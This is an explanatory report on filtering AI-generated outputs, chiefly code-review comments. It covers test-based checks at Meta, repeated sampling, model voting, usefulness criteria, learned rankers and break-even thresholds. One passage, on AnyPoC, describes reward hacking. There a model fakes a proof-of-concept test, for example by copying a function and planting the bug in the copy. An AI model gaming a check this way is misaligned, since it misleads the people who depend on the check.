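HALLMARK covers only the details of a reference. A reference to a real paper with the right authors, title and year would pass, even if the paper says the opposite of what the candidate cites it for. Detecting that error requires fetching the paper and comparing the claim with its text.

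### Running the code

A claim about what a program does can often be tested by running the program. Meta has published unusually detailed counts of how many AI-written unit tests pass each step of a filter that works this way. Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's first version, TestGen-LLM. Its filter first tries to build each test. The build fails if the code has syntax errors or uses things that don't exist. The filter then runs the test five times and discards it if any run fails. Finally, it checks whether the test runs any lines of product code that the existing tests missed. In a trial on Instagram code, a quarter of the candidate tests passed the filter.

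| Step | Share of all candidates left | Share that survived this step |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 75% | 75% |
| Passes all five runs | 57% | 76% |
| Covers new lines | 25% | 44% |

Each test that survives TestGen-LLM's filters has already built, passed and covered new lines, which a judge model cannot guarantee. The test may still not be worth having, and Meta's engineers accepted 73 percent of the tool's recommendations when they reviewed them.

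The filter also discards good tests. A failing test may have found a real bug, but it more likely contains a wrong expectation. TestGen-LLM can't distinguish the two, so it discards every failing test. The last step, which requires tests to cover new lines, also discards tests that run old lines in a new way, for example with unusual data. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) measured this second loss in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, using ACH, a later system that replaces the coverage requirement.

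ACH has an LLM plant a bug in a copy of the code, then write a test that fails on the copy and passes on the original. The system made 9,095 such copies, and a judge model ruled out almost half because the edit did not change what the code did. From the other 4,660 copies, ACH produced 571 tests, each able to catch a bug that no existing test caught. TestGen-LLM's last step would have discarded 277 of these tests because they covered no new lines.

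### When a failing test is the point

A filter for bug reports has to keep the tests that fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a new code change and looks for those that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. About 1 percent of the tests did so (231 of 22,126). The most productive method reached 6.4 percent by first asking an LLM what the change was for and what could go wrong with it.

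Such a failure proves that the program now behaves differently, but that is usually why programmers change code, so most of these failures are false alarms. Meta's system checks them further with fixed rules and LLM judges. Some rules detect mundane causes, such as a web server that was down. Others detect conflicts between the result and the programmer's purpose. For example, any change in behaviour is suspicious if the programmer meant to tidy the code without changing what it does. The LLM judges read the test, the result and the code change, and estimate whether the programmer would be surprised.

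Discarding the candidates with the lowest scores cut the number that people had to read by about 70 percent, and Becker and colleagues believe that they lost no real bugs this way. The team then contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. (These counts come from different periods, so they do not form one continuous series from 22,126 tests to eight bugs.)

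Only one in five of the reports that reached an engineer was right, which would be poor for an ordinary review tool. Meta made this tolerable by sending the engineer a simple question, along the lines of "this used to be true and is now false, is that expected?", instead of a failing test to debug. Engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm.

### Reproducing a security flaw

Security claims suit this kind of check better, because programmers rarely intend to let strangers run commands on their database. To test the SQL injection warning from the start of this report, a tool could send the program an input containing a database command and check whether the database runs it.

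OpenAI sells a tool that works on this principle. According to its documentation, *Codex Security*, the tool reads a project's code, identifies what an attacker might want from it, and looks for likely flaws. It then tries to confirm the strongest suspicions in an isolated sandbox before showing them to anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* adds that if users set up an environment for their own project, the tool tests suspected flaws against the running system. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during the trial. The company improved several parts of the tool in that time, so the drop can't be attributed to the sandbox alone.

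*AnyPoC* (2026) takes the same approach to bugs in general. It requires a "proof of concept", a test that reliably triggers the bug, and treats a bug report as unconfirmed without one. According to the paper, other systems have a second model check the report, but the result is still only text that a person has to verify.

This moves the difficulty to the test itself. *AnyPoC* lists reward hacking among its challenges, which here means meeting the demand for a proof without proving anything. The model might write a test that crashes because of its own mistake, or one that copies the suspect function, adds the bug to the copy and triggers it there. Meta's requirement that a test pass on the old version rules out some of these tests, since one that always crashes would fail on both versions, but for a bug that has been in the code for years, there may be no good version to compare with.

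A failed attempt to reproduce a bug is also weak evidence that it isn't there. The bug may need a particular database, rare timing or a month of accumulated data, none of which the sandbox has. If the filter withholds every bug report it cannot reproduce, it will tend to lose the bugs that are hardest to find by other means. Many review comments, such as that a name is misleading or a design will be hard to extend, can't be tested by running code at all.

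### Asking the same model again

When a claim can't be checked against a catalogue or by running code, a filter can still put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. The theory is that the answers will agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it hasn't. Two methods from 2023, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, made this idea popular.

Suppose a model writes that a town's library opened in 1931. The filter prompts the model for the year five more times, with the randomness set high enough for the answers to vary, and gets "1931", "It opened in 1931", "1931", "1928" and "1934".

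SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer and averages the results. In its simplest form, a sentence's score is the share of new answers that fail to support it. If two of five new answers fail to support the sentence, its score is 0.4. A score of 0 means that all of the new answers support it, and 1 means that none do.

Semantic entropy ignores the original answer and measures how widely the new ones are spread. It first sorts them into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each follows from the other. Here the groups contain three, one and one answers, or shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups, where p is each group's share:

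−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score 2.32. Answers are grouped by meaning because the same fact can be worded differently. If "1931" and "It opened in 1931" counted as different answers, the score would rise to 1.92 and overstate the model's uncertainty. The method also works for more than facts, and *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses it to find invalid AI-written software tests.

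Suppose the library opened in 1931, but the model learned 1928 from a mistaken web page. It answers "1928" all five times, and both methods give it a perfect score. Repeated sampling measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats from one sample to the next. Larger models made these errors about as often as smaller models did, or more often, though they made far fewer errors that vary between samples. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on the repeated errors. If this pattern continues, sampling will become less useful as models improve, because it will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

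The invented skills show the same difference between strong and weak models. Yuan and colleagues put 500 of their requests to seven set-ups ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, its most common invention came up 7.8 times in ten on average, and in 53 percent of cases it came up every time. For example, it recommended "citation-compass" in all ten runs when the real skill was "citation-chasing-mapping". The open models' most common inventions came up only 1.5 to 2.0 times in ten. Sampling would therefore have exposed many of the open models' inventions but missed most of Sonnet's.

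Asking the model directly whether a name is real did not work either. In another of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, seven models answered "no" to about nine in ten of the names they had recommended and recognised only 10 percent of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy was 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. An AI code reviewer asked to name the most serious problem in a large change might name a different one each time, and all of them might be real. Sampling suits questions with one short answer, so a filter checking a review comment would do better to turn it into such a question ("can this value be null on line 40?") and ask that several times.

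### Reading the model's confidence

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A less demanding method uses the probabilities a model calculates for each token as it generates text, and treats low probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, tested this method on AI-written review comments, along with measures of which parts of the code most influenced the wording.

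The results were poor. The best single measure had an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Combining measures raised this to 0.69, but some of them compare the comment with a human-written one on the same code, which a live product doesn't have. Without those measures, the combined AUROC was 0.66. The combined measures classified 82.7 percent of comments correctly, but a detector that labelled every comment "hallucinated" would have done nearly as well, because about four in five comments were hallucinated once Liu and colleagues had left out the unclear and uninformative ones.

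One of their examples suggests why confidence is misleading here. A programmer had added the value `false` to a function call, and the AI reviewer suggested passing `tlsClientConfig` to the function, which both the old and new code already did. The comment was useless, but the model was very confident about the words `tlsClientConfig` and `dial` because it could copy both from the code. High confidence in a name is therefore weak evidence that the sentence around it makes sense.

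The three models that wrote the comments were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and are now old. Liu and colleagues also measured confidence in a single answer, so their results don't show how well repeated sampling would work on review comments.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's fixed ideas. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that repeated errors often differ from one LLM to another, and that detection improved when the detector also used the internal activity of a second model. A simpler version is to show an answer only if two models give it independently. (Models do share some errors, which limits this method.)

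Yuan and colleagues tried such a vote on the skill names. Requiring two models to agree removed 92.8 percent of the invented names but kept only 44.8 percent of the real ones. Requiring three removed over 98 percent of the invented names and kept 21.9 percent of the real ones. If 360 of 1,000 recommended names were invented, roughly the average rate in the study, the two-model vote would let through about 26 invented names and 287 of the 640 real ones.

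The vote works somewhat less well when every recommendation is counted, rather than each distinct name once. Invented names shared by several set-ups came up more often than the rest, making up 7.2 percent of the invented names but 15.3 percent of the false recommendations. The vote would therefore have stopped about 85 percent of the false recommendations.

Voting favours the answers that are easiest to think of. Six models came up with "classification-model-builder", which sounds like the name of a skill, while only one of them might know a real skill with an odd name. For skills, a registry look-up is clearly the better filter, since it keeps a real name even if only one model found it. Voting makes more sense where no registry exists.

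LinkedIn's code reviewer treats agreement between AI models as strong evidence of a problem, but doesn't require it. According to InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale*, several AI reviewers built on different models examine the same pull request independently. If only one reviewer reports a problem, it goes to a separate verification step. The system then removes suggestions that are cosmetic, irrelevant, inconsistent with the project or already dealt with. LinkedIn engineer Chen (2026) says in a conference abstract that the independent reviewers are meant to reduce the blind spots of any one model.

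This avoids the main drawback of the two-model vote. When only one model is good enough to notice a subtle bug, a strict vote would always discard the finding, even though it is the kind a reviewer should least want to lose. However, every lone finding needs an extra check, and the system is only as good as that check.

To see whether engineers used the suggestions, LinkedIn automatically compared 5,230 sampled comments from 1,727 pull requests with the code that engineers finally merged. According to InfoQ, they had accepted 63.9 percent of the suggestions. The rate varied a lot by type:

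| Type of suggestion | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Concurrency bugs (operations that interfere when they run at the same time) | 100% |
| Logic errors | 80% |
| Bug fixes | 58.1% |
| Refactoring | 43.5% |
| Security fixes | 40.6% |

InfoQ gives no counts for the separate types, so the 100 percent figure could come from only a few comments. The figure for security may be low because the warnings were wrong more often, or because engineers judged the risks too small to bother with.

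LinkedIn's overall rate is well above the 38.7 percent Atlassian reports for its reviewer, but Atlassian looks at the next commit and LinkedIn at the merged code, so LinkedIn's engineers have longer to act. DoorDash reports 60.2 percent for its own reviewer, counting only findings of high or critical severity, compared with 46 percent for the outside product it used before. LinkedIn's figure also combines findings that several reviewers agreed on with findings from a single reviewer that passed verification. Separate acceptance rates for the two would show how much agreement between reviewers affects acceptance.

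## Screening out vague, trivial and irrelevant outputs

A comment can be factually correct and still waste the reader's time. ByteDance's "magic number" comment, for example, applied a coding standard correctly but received a thumbs-down. The company had trained its second model to remove hallucinations and factual errors, and the comment contained neither. Sun and colleagues report that magic numbers and strings account for 20.6 percent of the tool's comments, the second-largest category. Programmers changed the flagged code after 18.9 percent of these comments.

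Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, had an even more lopsided mix of comments. Choi (2024) reports in *How to Make LLMs Shut Up* that about 19 percent of the reviewer's comments were good, 2 percent were wrong, and 79 percent were "nits", true remarks that the programmer didn't care about. A perfect fact-checker would have removed only the wrong 2 percent, leaving the share of good comments at about 19 percent.

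Still, nearly one in five of ByteDance's comments about magic numbers were followed by a code change, so banning them all would probably remove some that people wanted. Whether a true comment is worth showing depends on the code and the reader. Builders can write down what they think readers want, or infer it from how readers responded to earlier comments.

### Breaking "useful" into smaller questions

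Writing down a criterion for useful outputs requires almost no data, but the wording matters. Sourcery, a small company with its own AI code reviewer, first told the generator in its prompt that comments had to be useful. Gilboy reports in *Improving LLM Responses After the Fact* that this didn't help. Nor did telling the model to explain why each comment was useful as it wrote it, or asking it afterwards which of its comments were useful, because it always came up with a plausible defence. Sourcery then asked a separate LLM the same general question, "is this comment useful?" That also changed little, with 43 percent of comments useful in one condition and 42 percent in the other.

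The company then listed the criteria for a useful comment: factually correct, valid for the code, actionable, specific to this change, correct in context, consistent with the rest of the pull request, and valuable to the author. A separate LLM checked every comment against each criterion, answering yes or no and explaining its answer. Sourcery kept the four checks that helped most (validity, actionability, specificity and value), and the share of useful comments rose from the low 40s to about 60 percent.

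If filtering alone caused that rise, the four checks must have removed at least half of the useless comments. But this is a small company's own account, and it gives no date or number of comments. Sourcery's team also rated the comments itself and did not always agree on which were useful. Gilboy reports that the four checks did not remove too many useful comments, but does not say what share they removed.

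The narrower questions probably work because they leave the judge less room to choose its own standard. "Is this specific?" has a fairly clear test, which is whether the comment would fit any other pull request equally well. People benefit from clear definitions too. In *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), two researchers sorted human-written review comments into "valid" ones, which clearly request an improvement to the code, and "noisy" ones, which don't. Their agreement on the first 50 comments was only 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences, and they turned what they had learned into written guidelines.

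The researchers then gave LLMs the definitions and had them do the same sorting. Of the 270 comments in the labelled sample, 172 (64 percent) were valid. Of the comments the LLMs accepted, 66 to 85 percent were valid, depending on the model and prompt, so the worst combination was hardly better than accepting every comment. The LLMs caught 51 to 89 percent of the noisy comments.

Liu and colleagues were cleaning training data for comment generators, so they could filter strictly. Their strictest setting removed 66 percent of the data, although only 36 percent of the labelled sample was noisy. If the sample is representative, that setting must have discarded nearly half of the valid comments or more. The generators still improved when trained on the remaining data, but a product that filtered this strictly would withhold many valid comments from its users.

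Their definition would also be wrong for some products. It counts "Why do we have this flag?" as noise because the comment doesn't request a change. By that standard, Meta's question to engineers about whether a change in behaviour was expected would also be noise, even though asking it made the company's many false alarms tolerable.

### Advice for peer reviewers

Written criteria have been tested on a large scale outside software. In late 2024, the machine-learning conference ICLR used LLMs to suggest how human peer reviewers could improve their reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting. The system, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), mainly looked for vague criticism such as "not novel" and suggested what the reviewer could add. The suggestions could themselves be vague or pointless, so they needed a filter.

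Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read the paper and the review and wrote suggestions. A third copy merged the two lists, keeping the better version where they overlapped. A fourth, the critic, checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the paper, corrected or removed faulty suggestions, and deleted nitpicks. A fifth put the result into a standard format.

The prompt defined an actionable review comment as one that identifies the section, figure or table concerned, states the problem explicitly, and explains why it matters. The comment should also give an example of the problem and an example of a fix. The prompt included comments that already met this standard, so that the model would leave them unchanged.

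LLMs then ran four tests on the finished suggestions and rejected any that merely praised the reviewer, gave advice to the paper's authors instead of the reviewer, restated what the reviewer had written, or had the wrong format. In one case of restatement, a reviewer had asked for examples or clarification of the phrase "enhancing the accountability of the output". The system called this a good point and suggested asking the authors for examples or clarification. Because the suggestion is accurate, polite and specific, a judge that saw it without the original comment would probably pass it, even though it adds nothing to that comment.

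The team needed little data for this. They refined the prompts on 50 poor reviews from the previous year and wrote up to five test cases for each of the four tests.

The conference randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of them and withheld its suggestions on another 829 because they failed the tests twice. The remaining 18,946 reviews received feedback, so the final tests blocked about 4 percent of the feedback that would otherwise have been sent. The critic may have removed much more, but Thakkar and colleagues don't give a count.

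Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. This is good evidence that the system as a whole had an effect, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because no group received unfiltered suggestions. Even after filtering, reviewers adopted only 17.7 percent of the 69,836 individual suggestions.

Strict factual checking also affected which suggestions the system made. It could tell a reviewer that the paper already answered a question, but only if this was certain and it could quote the passage. It therefore rarely did so, and nearly all its suggestions were requests to be more specific. Such requests are hard to get wrong, so tightening only the factual check may make the output safer and blander.

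### Scores and rankings

Scoring comments makes it possible to rank those that would all pass a yes/no check. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this at the short-video company Kuaishou. Each AI reviewer rates its own comments from 1 to 7 on whether they are nitpicks, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. A low score means that the comment is a nitpick, that the problem isn't real or that it is minor, depending on the question.

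The system discards any comment that scores 4 or below on either of the first two questions. It sorts the rest by severity and keeps the top few (five in the main set-up). Three reviewers work through the same code in this way. A "meta-reviewer" merges their comments and drops any that only one reviewer made. Finally, a validator looks at the original code again, re-scores the surviving comments on the same three questions and removes the weak ones.

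Lu and colleagues tested the system on past code changes that had caused the company losses. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 405B, which read each change together with the code that assigns its variables. The single-reviewer rows are averages of three runs.

| Stage | Known faults found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| Low scores dropped | 33.3% | 92.0% |
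| Ten most severe kept | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Five most severe kept | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three most severe kept | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Three reviewers, comments merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Validator added | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The severity ranking helped little. Cutting the list from ten comments to three lost nearly half of the faults the reviewer had found, while the false alarm rate fell by only about one percentage point. If the real faults had been near the top of the list, that rate would have fallen much further.

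The validator had a larger effect, but it also caused the system to find fewer faults. Judging by the percentages, the test probably contained 45 faults, in which case the number found fell from 14 to 9. Lu and colleagues attribute these losses to problems such as comments attached to slightly wrong lines, inputs too long for the model, and scores that varied between runs.

The false alarm rate may also be misleading. One version of the system, with a smaller model, found none of the faults but had a false alarm rate of only 46.7 percent, or 21 in 45. It probably made no comments on the other 24 changes, and each of those counted as zero. If so, a filter can lower the rate just by suppressing the reviewer's comments. Any comment that missed the known fault also appears to have counted as a false alarm, even if it described another real problem.

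Scoring worked less well for Greptile, which gave an LLM the diff, had it rate the severity of each comment from 1 to 10, and removed everything below 7. Choi reports that the ratings were nearly random and that the extra step made the tool very slow. Both systems used older models, so current ones may rank better.

A medical system had more success by tying severity to concrete examples. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o reads it and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The same model writes the advice and chooses the colour, so there is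 no separate filter, but the colour determines which advice interrupts the clinician.

Penda's prompt contains examples of each colour for each part of the visit. In these examples, missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, and far too often. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required the clinics to change their record-keeping too drastically. Penda therefore relaxed the standard. The alerts had the same fault as ByteDance's magic-number comment. They correctly applied a rule that their recipients followed less strictly.

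In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it. This result reflects the whole tool, including the training and encouragement Penda gave its staff, and doesn't measure how well the model chose colours. Penda had an advantage over Greptile because its clinics share one set of protocols that a prompt can spell out. Greptile's customers disagree about what counts as a nit, so no single scale could suit them all.

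### Learning from what programmers changed

A builder with enough users can train a filter on their behaviour. The second of Atlassian's two checks is such a classifier, which the company calls a comment ranker. It is meant to remove comments such as "Add a blank line here" and "Good job!", which can easily pass a judge that checks only for factual errors.

Atlassian started with ModernBERT, a free model that can be adapted to classify text and is far smaller than the LLMs that write the comments. The company then collected more than 53,000 comments that its reviewer had made on Atlassian's own code. It labelled each comment by whether the code's author later changed the line it was attached to, so nobody had to judge the comments by hand.

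A tokenizer splits each comment into tokens and converts them into numbers that the model can process. Atlassian added a final layer to ModernBERT that converts the model's representation of the comment into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the programmer will change the code. Suppose the model gives a comment 0.3, but the programmer did change the line. The correct answer was 1, so the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring the score closer to 1. It does this for every training comment, going through the whole set several times. Atlassian then tests the model on comments it left out of training. The process takes a few hours on graphics processors.

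The system posts a comment only if its score reaches a threshold. Atlassian says the classifier gets only the text of the comment, not the code, so it can learn which kinds of comment programmers tend to act on but not whether a particular comment is true. The SQL injection warning from the start of this report would get the same score on a diff full of unsafe queries as on one with no SQL at all. Atlassian therefore still needs the factual judge that runs first. It plans to give the classifier more information, including the diff, the file type and the title of the pull request.

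Reading only the text may have made the classifier more robust to a change of generator. Atlassian had trained it on comments by GPT-4o and expected it to do worse after the switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the share of comments that led to code changes stayed about the same, both overall and within categories such as bugs and readability. The classifier was less robust to new types of project, and Atlassian had to retrain it when extending the tool to all the company's code.

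The labels have a weakness that more data won't cure, because people act on comments for reasons other than importance. ByteDance's figures for its own tool show how large the differences between categories can be:

| Type of comment | Share of all comments | Code later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data format, conversion and comparison errors | 1.3% | 41.4% |
| Spelling errors | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Null pointers (use of a missing value) | 22.8% | 27.6% |
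| Magic numbers and strings | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| SQL injection | 0.08% | 11.5% |
| Variable naming conventions | 0.6% | 5.9% |

Programmers acted on spelling corrections nearly three times as often as on SQL injection warnings. The SQL figure probably comes from only about 26 comments, and many of those warnings may have been false. Spelling mistakes also take seconds to fix and are hard to dispute. A classifier trained on which comments programmers acted on could learn to prefer spelling corrections to security warnings, even though one correct security warning may be worth more than all the spelling corrections together.

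The labels also cover only comments that people saw. Atlassian's earlier filters, for example, posted only certain categories of comment. If those filters were removing a useful kind of comment while the company gathered its data, the classifier would have had few examples to learn from that such comments were useful.

### Learning one team's dislikes

Greptile wanted a filter that could learn each customer's tastes. It had tried giving the generator examples of good and bad comments, but the model picked up superficial features of the examples and did worse. The company rejected fine-tuning because it was too slow and expensive and would tie the product to one model.

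Its solution was to compare each new comment with comments the same team had already rated. An embedding model converts each comment into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter measures how closely two vectors **a** and **b** point in the same direction, which is called their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

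Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

Greptile blocks a new comment if its similarity to at least three different comments that the team has voted down exceeds a threshold, unless it is also that similar to three comments the team has voted up. Comments that resemble neither group pass, so the filter blocks nothing for a new customer until the team has voted down at least three comments.

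Within two weeks, the share of comments that existing users dealt with before merging rose from 19 percent to more than 55 percent. Choi explains that most nits belong to a small number of types, so a few votes against each type can filter out many of them. If the filter alone caused the rise, it must have removed at least 81 percent of the comments that programmers would have ignored, which is a lot for such a simple rule. Programmers may also have started paying more attention, since Choi reports that they had been ignoring all the comments when there were too many.

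A filter that blocks comments similar to rejected ones can block a correct comment because the earlier ones were wrong. For example, if a team votes down three false warnings about missing values, the filter might block a fourth that describes a real crash. According to *Reducing Nitpicks*, a page of Greptile's current documentation, the tool now stops making a type of comment after the team has ignored it three or more times. As a safeguard, it never suppresses certain serious types, including security vulnerabilities, memory leaks, infinite loops and null pointer errors.

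The exemption covers false warnings as well as real ones. The false SQL injection warning would count as a security issue, so this filter would let it through however often the team had ignored similar warnings, and only a factual check could stop it. Greptile also now treats ignoring a comment as a sign of dislike. This gives it far more data than votes do, but a programmer may ignore a good comment because a deadline is close.

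### Suppressing categories

Uber combines several of these methods. Three AI assistants write candidate comments, one looking for bugs, one for breaches of Uber's coding practices and one for security flaws. Each assistant has its own version of the confidence-scoring prompt. Roy Choudhary and colleagues explain that the threshold depends on the assistant, the programming language and the category of comment, so a naming suggestion in Python can need a higher score than a bug report in Go. After the merging step, a classifier labels each comment with a category, such as "correctness:null-check" or "readability:naming", so that the system can suppress categories Uber's engineers rarely value.

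The engineers disliked comments on readability and style, small changes to logging, and performance improvements that made little difference. They liked reports of bugs and missing error handling. They also liked comments about Uber's coding practices, especially those with an example or a link to internal documentation.

With Claude 4 Sonnet writing the comments, Uber got its best F1 score when o4-mini-high assigned the confidence scores. The F1 score was 4.5 points lower with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Uber measured this on a set of code changes with known problems, which is an easy way to choose a grader before any user sees the results.

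Suppressing a category is quick, and anyone can understand the rule. ByteDance can also switch off a category without retraining its model, and it removes individual rules that programmers ignore. But the rule applies to every comment in the category. If Uber suppressed all minor performance comments, it would also lose the occasional one about code that runs millions of times a day.

Filtering by category helps only if some categories are more useful than others. Thakkar and colleagues sorted their suggestions to peer reviewers into five types, and reviewers adopted between 14 and 18 percent of each, with no statistically significant differences. Suppressing the least adopted type would therefore hardly have raised the overall adoption rate. ByteDance's categories vary much more, from 5.9 to 41.4 percent in the table above, so filtering by category could help more there.

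### Removing duplicates

A duplicate may be true, specific and important, so a filter that checks one comment at a time can't catch it. Duplicates are common in code review because tools often split a large change into pieces and review each piece separately. A programmer who makes the same mistake in five files may get five comments about it.

ByteDance removes duplicate comments as its last step. It converts each comment and its category into a vector of 512 numbers, groups the comments by cosine similarity, and keeps one from each group at random. This takes little computation, but the random choice may keep the vaguest version. When merging comments, the ICLR system instead had an LLM choose the best version, which requires another model call. At Kuaishou, where several reviewers examine the same code, the system also treats repetition as evidence that a problem is real.

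Comments with similar wording can point to separate problems. If the five files each lack the same check, keeping one comment at random alerts the programmer to only one of them. ByteDance's tool reviews the code again after the programmer changes it, so it may report the other four later, but that requires another round of review. A merged comment listing all five places would avoid this.

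## Choosing how strict the filter should be

A builder can make almost any filter stricter by raising its threshold or rewording its prompt. A stricter filter blocks more bad candidates but also more good ones, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that showing a good output is worth B to the user, showing a bad one costs C, and withholding a candidate has no effect either way. If a candidate has probability p of being good, showing it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when

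p > C / (B + C)

For example, if a correct review comment saves 30 minutes of debugging and a wrong one wastes 10, the tool should show every comment with more than a 25 percent chance of being correct, since 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so a builder can use minutes, money or a rough guess such as "a false alarm does a third as much harm as a real find does good".

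Reading takes time whether the comment is right or wrong. If it costs r, the condition becomes

p > (C + r) / (B + C)

If reading takes two minutes, the threshold in the example rises to 12/40, or 30 percent. Trębacz and colleagues use the same calculation for OpenAI's code reviewer. They take the expected saving from a correct finding, then subtract the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm.

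Under the same formula, a trivial comment should be filtered out even if it is certain to be correct. If a correct remark about a typo saves one minute but takes two to read, the threshold is 12/11, which is more than any probability can be.

The break-even probability is the minimum for showing a candidate comment, so the average probability among the comments shown will be higher. A tool with a 30 percent threshold might easily have a precision of 60 percent, because most of the comments it shows are well above the threshold. If a builder loosened the filter until overall precision fell to 30 percent, the tool would show many comments that are expected to do more harm than good.

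### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, and a judge model's score usually isn't one. If a judge's scores are calibrated, about 80 percent of the candidates scoring 0.8 are good. LLMs also tend to give only a few round numbers. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) added a small random amount to each of their judge's confidence scores because the scores were so bunched together. This let them place a threshold between candidates with the same original score.

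A builder can calibrate a judge by labelling a sample of candidates as good or bad and counting the good ones at each score. The table shows an invented sample of 500 candidates, of which 200 are good.

| Judge's score | Good candidates | Share shown if this is the lowest score allowed | Share of shown outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 85 of 100 | 20% | 15% |
| 7–8 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 27.5% |
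| 5–6 | 35 of 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 3–4 | 15 of 100 | 80% | 51% |
| 1–2 | 5 of 100 | 100% | 60% |

A score of 5 or 6 out of 10 here means a probability of 35 percent, although it sounds like an even chance. If the break-even probability is 30 percent, the tool should show everything that scores 5 or more. If false alarms start to do more harm and the break-even probability rises to 50 percent, the cut-off moves up to 7.

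The last two columns give a curve of error against the share of candidates shown. If the judge guessed at random, the curve would be flat at 60 percent, because withholding candidates at random doesn't change the proportion of bad ones. The more steeply the error falls as the filter withholds more, the better the judge separates good candidates from bad. The curve also allows a fair comparison of two filters at the same share shown, since withholding more is usually enough to raise precision.

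Statisticians call this problem selective prediction. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases, for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the modern theory in 2010. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) credits them with selective accuracy, which is accuracy measured only on the questions a model answers.

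Altinisik and colleagues' results show that this measure can be misleading when used alone. They gave trivia questions to small models and compared several ways of getting a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. One withholds the answer when repeated samples disagree. Another trains the model to refuse questions like those it previously got wrong. Their own method, VeriFY, trains the model to write and answer a related question, answer the original again, and decline if its two answers conflict. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B per 100 questions, with a net value calculated using the rule above. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses either 1 or 3.

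| Method | Right | Wrong | Net value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Net value if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.5 | 40.5 | 15.0 | −66.0 |
| Withhold when samples disagree | 14.8 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| Refusal training | 33.5 | 5.7 | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| VeriFY (one of three versions) | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 8.9 |

The sampling check has the best selective accuracy, at nearly 90 percent, but it answers only about one question in six. If right and wrong answers are weighted equally, it is slightly worse than no intervention, and VeriFY is best. Refusal training is best when a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one. These methods change when the model itself answers instead of adding a second stage, but the same calculation applies to a filter.

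### The starting error rate

A filter's value also depends on how many bad candidates the generator writes. For example, a filter with a catch rate of 80 percent and a loss rate of 10 percent might screen 1,000 candidates.

| | 500 bad candidates | 50 bad candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates removed | 400 | 40 |
| Good candidates removed | 50 | 95 |
| Precision without the filter | 50% | 95% |
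| Precision with the filter | 81.8% | 98.8% |
| Share of withheld candidates that were good | 11% | 70% |

With the poor generator, the filter removes eight bad candidates for each good one, but with the better generator it removes more good candidates than bad. Precision rises in both cases, so a builder who watches only precision would not notice that the filter is removing mostly good candidates from the better generator.

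If e is the generator's error rate, c the catch rate and l the loss rate, the filter is worth having when

e × c × C > (1 − e) × l × B

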